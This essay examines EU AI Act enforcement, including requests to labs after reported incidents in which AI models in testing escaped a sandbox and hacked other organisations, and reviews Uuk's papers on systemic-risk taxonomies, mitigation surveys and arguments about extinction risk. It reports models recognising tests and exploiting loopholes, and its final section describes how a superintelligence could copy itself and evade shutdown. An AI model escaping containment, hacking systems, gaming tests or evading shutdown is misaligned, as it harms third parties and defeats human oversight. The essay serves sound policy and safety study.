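Clegg said at the same event that voluntary self-regulation by AI companies was "not going to work". He wanted baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everyone, though not necessarily tests before release.

Uuk had responded two months earlier to the criticism that the law was obsolete. He acknowledged a gap in the Commission's draft but said that FLI and others had noticed it before ChatGPT's release, and that the Council and Parliament had fixed it in time. They also left the details to a Code, drafted with nearly a thousand stakeholders, that officials can update without amending the law.

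This is a fair correction to the story that ChatGPT took everyone by surprise, but it is less reassuring about the future. The legislators could add a chapter on general-purpose models because they hadn't yet passed the Act. When the next surprise comes, the Act will already be in force, and a new Code can't create duties that the Act lacks. Uuk also doesn't answer Clegg's complaint about the structure, since he shows that the institutions adapted the draft but not that the resulting law is coherent. He says that only enforcement will show whether the adaptation was enough.

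### Enforcement and the incidents of 2026

The first difficult cases arose before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 31 July, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to McNeil (2026) in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

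The Act may not apply, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The *New York Times* called the Hugging Face breach a murky area for this reason, in an article that Uuk summarised in his newsletter. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Commission says the Act's definitions already cover AI agents, systems that act by themselves, but an agent in a laboratory test may still fall under the exclusion.

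Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume the law doesn't cover models they keep in-house. Eliška Andrš co-wrote an FLI consultation response with Uuk, so the argument comes from one of his collaborators. OpenAI's own report found that a model used only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role" in the breach. The Act's preamble gives the argument some support. It exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is hard to describe a model's use as purely internal when the model breaks into another company's systems.

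In August, the Commission sent companies requests for information, which are the mildest of its formal powers and do not amount to a finding that a company broke the law. The reported recipients include OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the Code, and Meta, which had declined to. The Commission's most severe power is to order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. Voss is an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and belongs to the same party, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as opposition politics. Staffing figures give his criticism some support. Uuk wrote in July that the AI Office had more than 125 employees, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36, according to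 Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute responded to draft enforcement procedures for cases about AI systems rather than models. It broadly supported the rules on time limits for bringing cases and on access to the Commission's files, but asked for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

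Fines under the Act do not go to victims, so even strict enforcement would not compensate a company hacked by an AI agent. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims for damages easier, but later withdrew it. FLI had published a paper on that directive in November 2023, according to its *EU AI Act* page. Voss, Benifei and the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak now say that the incidents have exposed gaps in the law. Uuk told Jahangir that neither the public nor European businesses are "totally protected" when large companies run experiments that can cause harm. Virkkunen says the existing Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

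## Research on systemic risks and how to reduce them

The AI Act leaves much of the detail on systemic risk open. In November 2024, while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice, Uuk and academic co-authors published two papers on the subject. One classifies the risks, and the other reports which mitigations experts expect to work. A third paper, from 2025, examines common arguments against worrying that AI could cause human extinction.

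### Thirteen risks and fifty sources

For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues searched Web of Science, Scopus and the legal database MyHein for works that mention AI together with terms such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" or "societal impact". The search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts and settled disagreements by discussion. They then checked 112 documents in full and kept 86.

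From these, the authors drew 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. Some are broader or narrower than their names suggest. "Harms to non-humans" covers animals and also AI that might be able to suffer. "Warfare" means nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, while cyber warfare and arms races come under "security". "Irreversible change" means lasting damage to social structures, culture and relationships.

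The paper also lists 50 sources of risk. A risk is a kind of harm, and a source is something that causes or contributes to it. For example, damage to the climate is a risk, and the energy used to train AI is one of its sources. Other sources include the ability to enhance pathogens, races between developers, people's tendency to trust machines too much, and "algorithmic monoculture", where so many organisations rely on the same few models that one fault affects them all. The distinction is useful for regulation because a provider can change some of the sources, such as how much autonomy it gives a model, but can't directly change the state of democracy.

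The taxonomy doesn't always separate risks from their sources. It lists "governance" as a risk and "rapid development outpacing regulation" as a source, though they are nearly the same problem. Misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that people did not intend, is both a source and part of the definition of the control risk. Some sources also overlap, with two each on persuasion, the difficulty of attributing harm, and AI replacing people at work, so the total of 50 doesn't mean much. Another source, "limitations in model generative accuracy", is about convincing deepfakes, which are not really a failure of accuracy. A more practical problem is that the tables don't link each source to the risks it contributes to, which a provider would need to know before deciding what to fix.

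Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy was a first version based on a rapid reading of the 86 documents, many of which had not been peer reviewed. They chose their search terms after a brief, unstructured look at the literature, including a paper by Anthony Aguirre of FLI. They stress that the taxonomy lists the risks academics discuss and that they did not assess whether those risks are plausible. Its categories are in alphabetical order and can cover both well-documented and speculative dangers.

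The authors nevertheless suggest that policymakers could use the taxonomy to set priorities. For that they would need some idea of how likely and how severe each risk is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) addresses this with a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds. The study had 272 participants.

The taxonomy also covers more than the law does. It uses the Act's definition of systemic risk, which applies only to risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, but the literature search behind it included papers about AI of any kind. The sources of risk it lists include advertising-funded business models and badly paid data labelling, both of which are older than ChatGPT.

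The legal term is part of the problem. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain category instead of a concrete threshold for intervention. Other experts use the term differently. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) applies "systemic risks" to effects on jobs and human autonomy, and puts biological weapons and loss of control under other headings. Carina Prunkl, one of the report's two lead writers, also co-wrote the taxonomy.

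Uuk and his co-authors promised a more thorough version of their 2024 preprint, but it does not seem to have appeared. Nexa's notice for one of Uuk's talks, *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, apparently from late 2025, still describes the same 13 categories and 50 sources as "early findings". In July 2026, *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* still cited the preprint.

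### The Code's shorter list

The final Code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These correspond roughly to the taxonomy's warfare, control and security categories and to parts of its information and democracy categories. The other eight categories, including discrimination, the economy and the concentration of power, have no counterpart on the list. Signatories must also look for further systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion over which ones they identify.

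*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension during the drafting over whether to focus on extreme risks or give other risks equal weight. The paper criticises the resulting list for barely mentioning fundamental rights.

A short list has practical advantages. An evaluator can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen or break into a network, but no test of a single model will show whether AI is concentrating political power, and a test for "irreversible change" is hard to imagine. Researchers have already built tools around the four risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), for instance, rates 18 models on them with 1,188 test items from 19 existing benchmarks.

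Uuk and colleagues concluded from their review that systemic risks usually build up gradually from several causes, more like climate change than a sudden accident. If they are right, the Code requires the most work on risks that are easier to test for but less typical.

The Code's drafters probably took little of their list from the taxonomy, since all four risks appear in some form in the Act's preamble. The Code separates risks from their sources, as the taxonomy does, but the preamble also mentions both. The drafters also organised the sources better. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes their three-part scheme, which distinguishes between what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and the conditions in which people use it.

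### The AI Risk Repository

Uuk has contributed to a larger classification project led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The AI Risk Repository*, an online database, held 777 risks from 43 existing taxonomies when it launched (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). It held 1,725 risks from 74 documents by the time a paper of the same title appeared in the journal *Patterns* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). Uuk is one of ten authors.

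The Repository classifies each risk in two ways. One records whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the AI's release. The other sorts the harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The existing documents covered eight subdomains on average, and only 3 per cent mentioned the welfare of AI systems, which the 2024 taxonomy includes. About 62 per cent of the risks arise after release and 13 per cent before it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that this imbalance could lead people to overlook dangers during development.

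The 1,725 entries include duplicates, since many documents list the same risk under different names. The Repository also doesn't include the likelihood or severity of risks, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks consistently. Still, unlike the earlier taxonomy, it has regular updates and a published database, and it is probably more useful for checking whether one has missed a risk.

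### Which mitigations experts favour

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports a survey of experts about measures that providers could take. The researchers began with 37 measures from the literature, which 15 people rated before a workshop in California in June 2024. They then cut the list to 27 by dropping some and merging others. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination to take the main survey, and 76 completed it.

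Respondents said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and serious threats to public health, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. The paper's eight priorities are based on both sets of answers. Each range below shows the lowest and highest levels of expert agreement across the four risks.

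| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing procedure | 63–83% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Governance focused on risk, such as a chief risk officer | 59–79% |
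| Risk limits set by a third party that halt work if crossed | 51–78% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents included outside audits among the ten measures they picked. This result suited FLI, the lead author's employer, which had asked EU legislators for such audits in 2023. FLI had also wanted providers to check who their customers were, but more experts called these checks infeasible than any other measure.

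Merging measures probably raised some scores. Before the workshop, ethics reviews and a rule that two people must approve critical decisions were among the five lowest-rated measures. Both were then combined with risk officers and internal audits, and the combined measure ranked in the top eight. The leading measure also combines two things, incident reports and security information, so respondents who supported only one of them might still have agreed with the measure.

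These percentages show what respondents thought of the measures, not how well the measures work. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it. These assumptions made the measures easier to compare but excluded most of the reasons a measure might fail. Uuk and colleagues also didn't ask about costs, and they warn that agreement is not an endorsement. They nevertheless recommend that regulators make audits and incident reporting mandatory, a stronger conclusion than their questions support.

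The finding that at least 91 per cent of experts thought each measure feasible is weaker still. Respondents could mark a measure "not feasible", and the paper counted everyone who didn't as thinking it feasible, including those who answered "I don't know". Unlearning, a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, scored 92 per cent for feasibility this way, although the experts who commented on its feasibility called it immature and not robust.

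Only six respondents (7.9 per cent) worked in industry, compared with 17.2 per cent of those invited. Industry staff would have known most about what the measures involve in practice. The paper suggests that the many academics and non-profit staff in the sample may have made the answers more cautious or theoretical.

### Where the experts disagreed

The respondents' roughly 120 pages of written comments show more disagreement than the percentages do. Many experts thought a measure would work against concrete dangers, such as a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure, but doubted it would protect democracy or reduce bias. Safety drills, for example, prepare a company for an emergency but not for a slow loss of public trust. Data curation was an exception, since several experts considered it most useful against bias.

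They also disagreed about who should do the checking. Several thought companies would be biased towards release if they assessed their own models, but others doubted that governments or outside firms had the necessary expertise. Some feared audits would become a formality. Many of the doubts about risk limits were about whether a company would stop work while its competitors carried on.

The experts disagreed further about open models, because a provider can't filter outputs or restrict changes once anyone can download the model. One respondent called better protection of model files against theft a "no-brainer". Another strongly opposed any rule that would force developers of open models to close them.

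### What the Code and companies have adopted

Several of the eight priorities are now in the Code. Signatories must assess a model's risks before release and report serious incidents, both of which build on duties in the Act. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The Code lists filtering as one possible mitigation. Its measure on risk limits is weaker than the survey's because signatories set their own limits.

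The survey may have encouraged these choices, but most of the ideas were already common. Uuk and colleagues point out that the survey's top measures overlapped with what leading companies had promised the White House in 2023. One co-author, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, also worked on the Code, though the paper states that the study began earlier and was unrelated to that role.

Companies have taken some safety measures voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that several released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But they also report that testing before release has become less reliable, as models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it. Audits and risk assessments depend on such tests, so experts might rate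 these measures lower today than in 2024. Incident reporting is less affected because it deals with what has already gone wrong.

### Three arguments against worrying about extinction

Loss of control is one of the Code's four named risks, but some critics think regulators should not spend much effort on it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three of the critics' arguments as premises and conclusions. They took the arguments from interviews, blogs and opinion pieces because they found few academic versions. They use "existential risk" to mean human extinction, though philosophers often also include a permanent collapse of civilisation. The seven authors, most of them philosophers, released a preprint in January 2025, and Uuk announced the paper's publication in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* that November.

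The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. As the authors reconstruct it, such talk does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate, helping companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for the future.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Politicians have not neglected present harms either. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, but find the distraction argument largely unsupported.

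The paper has less evidence than this verdict suggests. Much of it comes from one blog post, which found that interest in present harms had held steady or grown, but not how much it would have grown otherwise. The Code, published after the preprint, gives the critics a better example than most in the paper, since discrimination is not among its named risks. The Act deals with discrimination mainly through its rules for high-risk systems. The EU has now delayed those rules, though the official reasons had nothing to do with extinction.

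The second argument is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, meaning ordinary faults such as carelessness, ignorance and malice. Reducing these faults therefore reduces the risk, and society has good reasons to reduce them anyway. On this view, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers who each act responsibly might together create something dangerous. A defender of the argument could call the researchers' lack of coordination a human frailty too, but then every harm from technology would count as one, and the first premise would be trivial. Deciding which faults matter most may also require studying the extreme scenarios. They conclude that the argument contains an important truth about regulation but does not show that this research is unnecessary.

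They are less convincing about money. They want critics to show why society can't afford to work on both approaches, but a critic could fairly answer that anyone asking for more funding should first show what it would achieve.

According to the third argument, humanity would pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could destroy it, and could intervene at each. People would have to build the system, and the psychologist Steven Pinker's version of the argument is "don't build one". They would also have to give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons and fail to switch it off.

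The paper dismisses every checkpoint after the decision whether to build a superintelligence, because once built, it could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone turned it off. The paper considers the decision whether to build it more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. FLI's 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, but no leading laboratory paused.

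This reply doesn't fully answer the point about resources. An AI with a lot of money would still need people to make its chips and run its power stations, at least until machines could do that work. The failed pause is also weak evidence, because it was voluntary. The Commission's power to order a model off the market is a checkpoint that doesn't need the company's agreement.

Melanie Mitchell, whose newsletter Uuk recommends, has called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". This may be the most important objection. The paper quotes it, but the three arguments address only whether the concern is a distraction, whether fixing human faults would be enough and whether people could intervene in time. Even if all three are correct, they do not show how likely extinction is.
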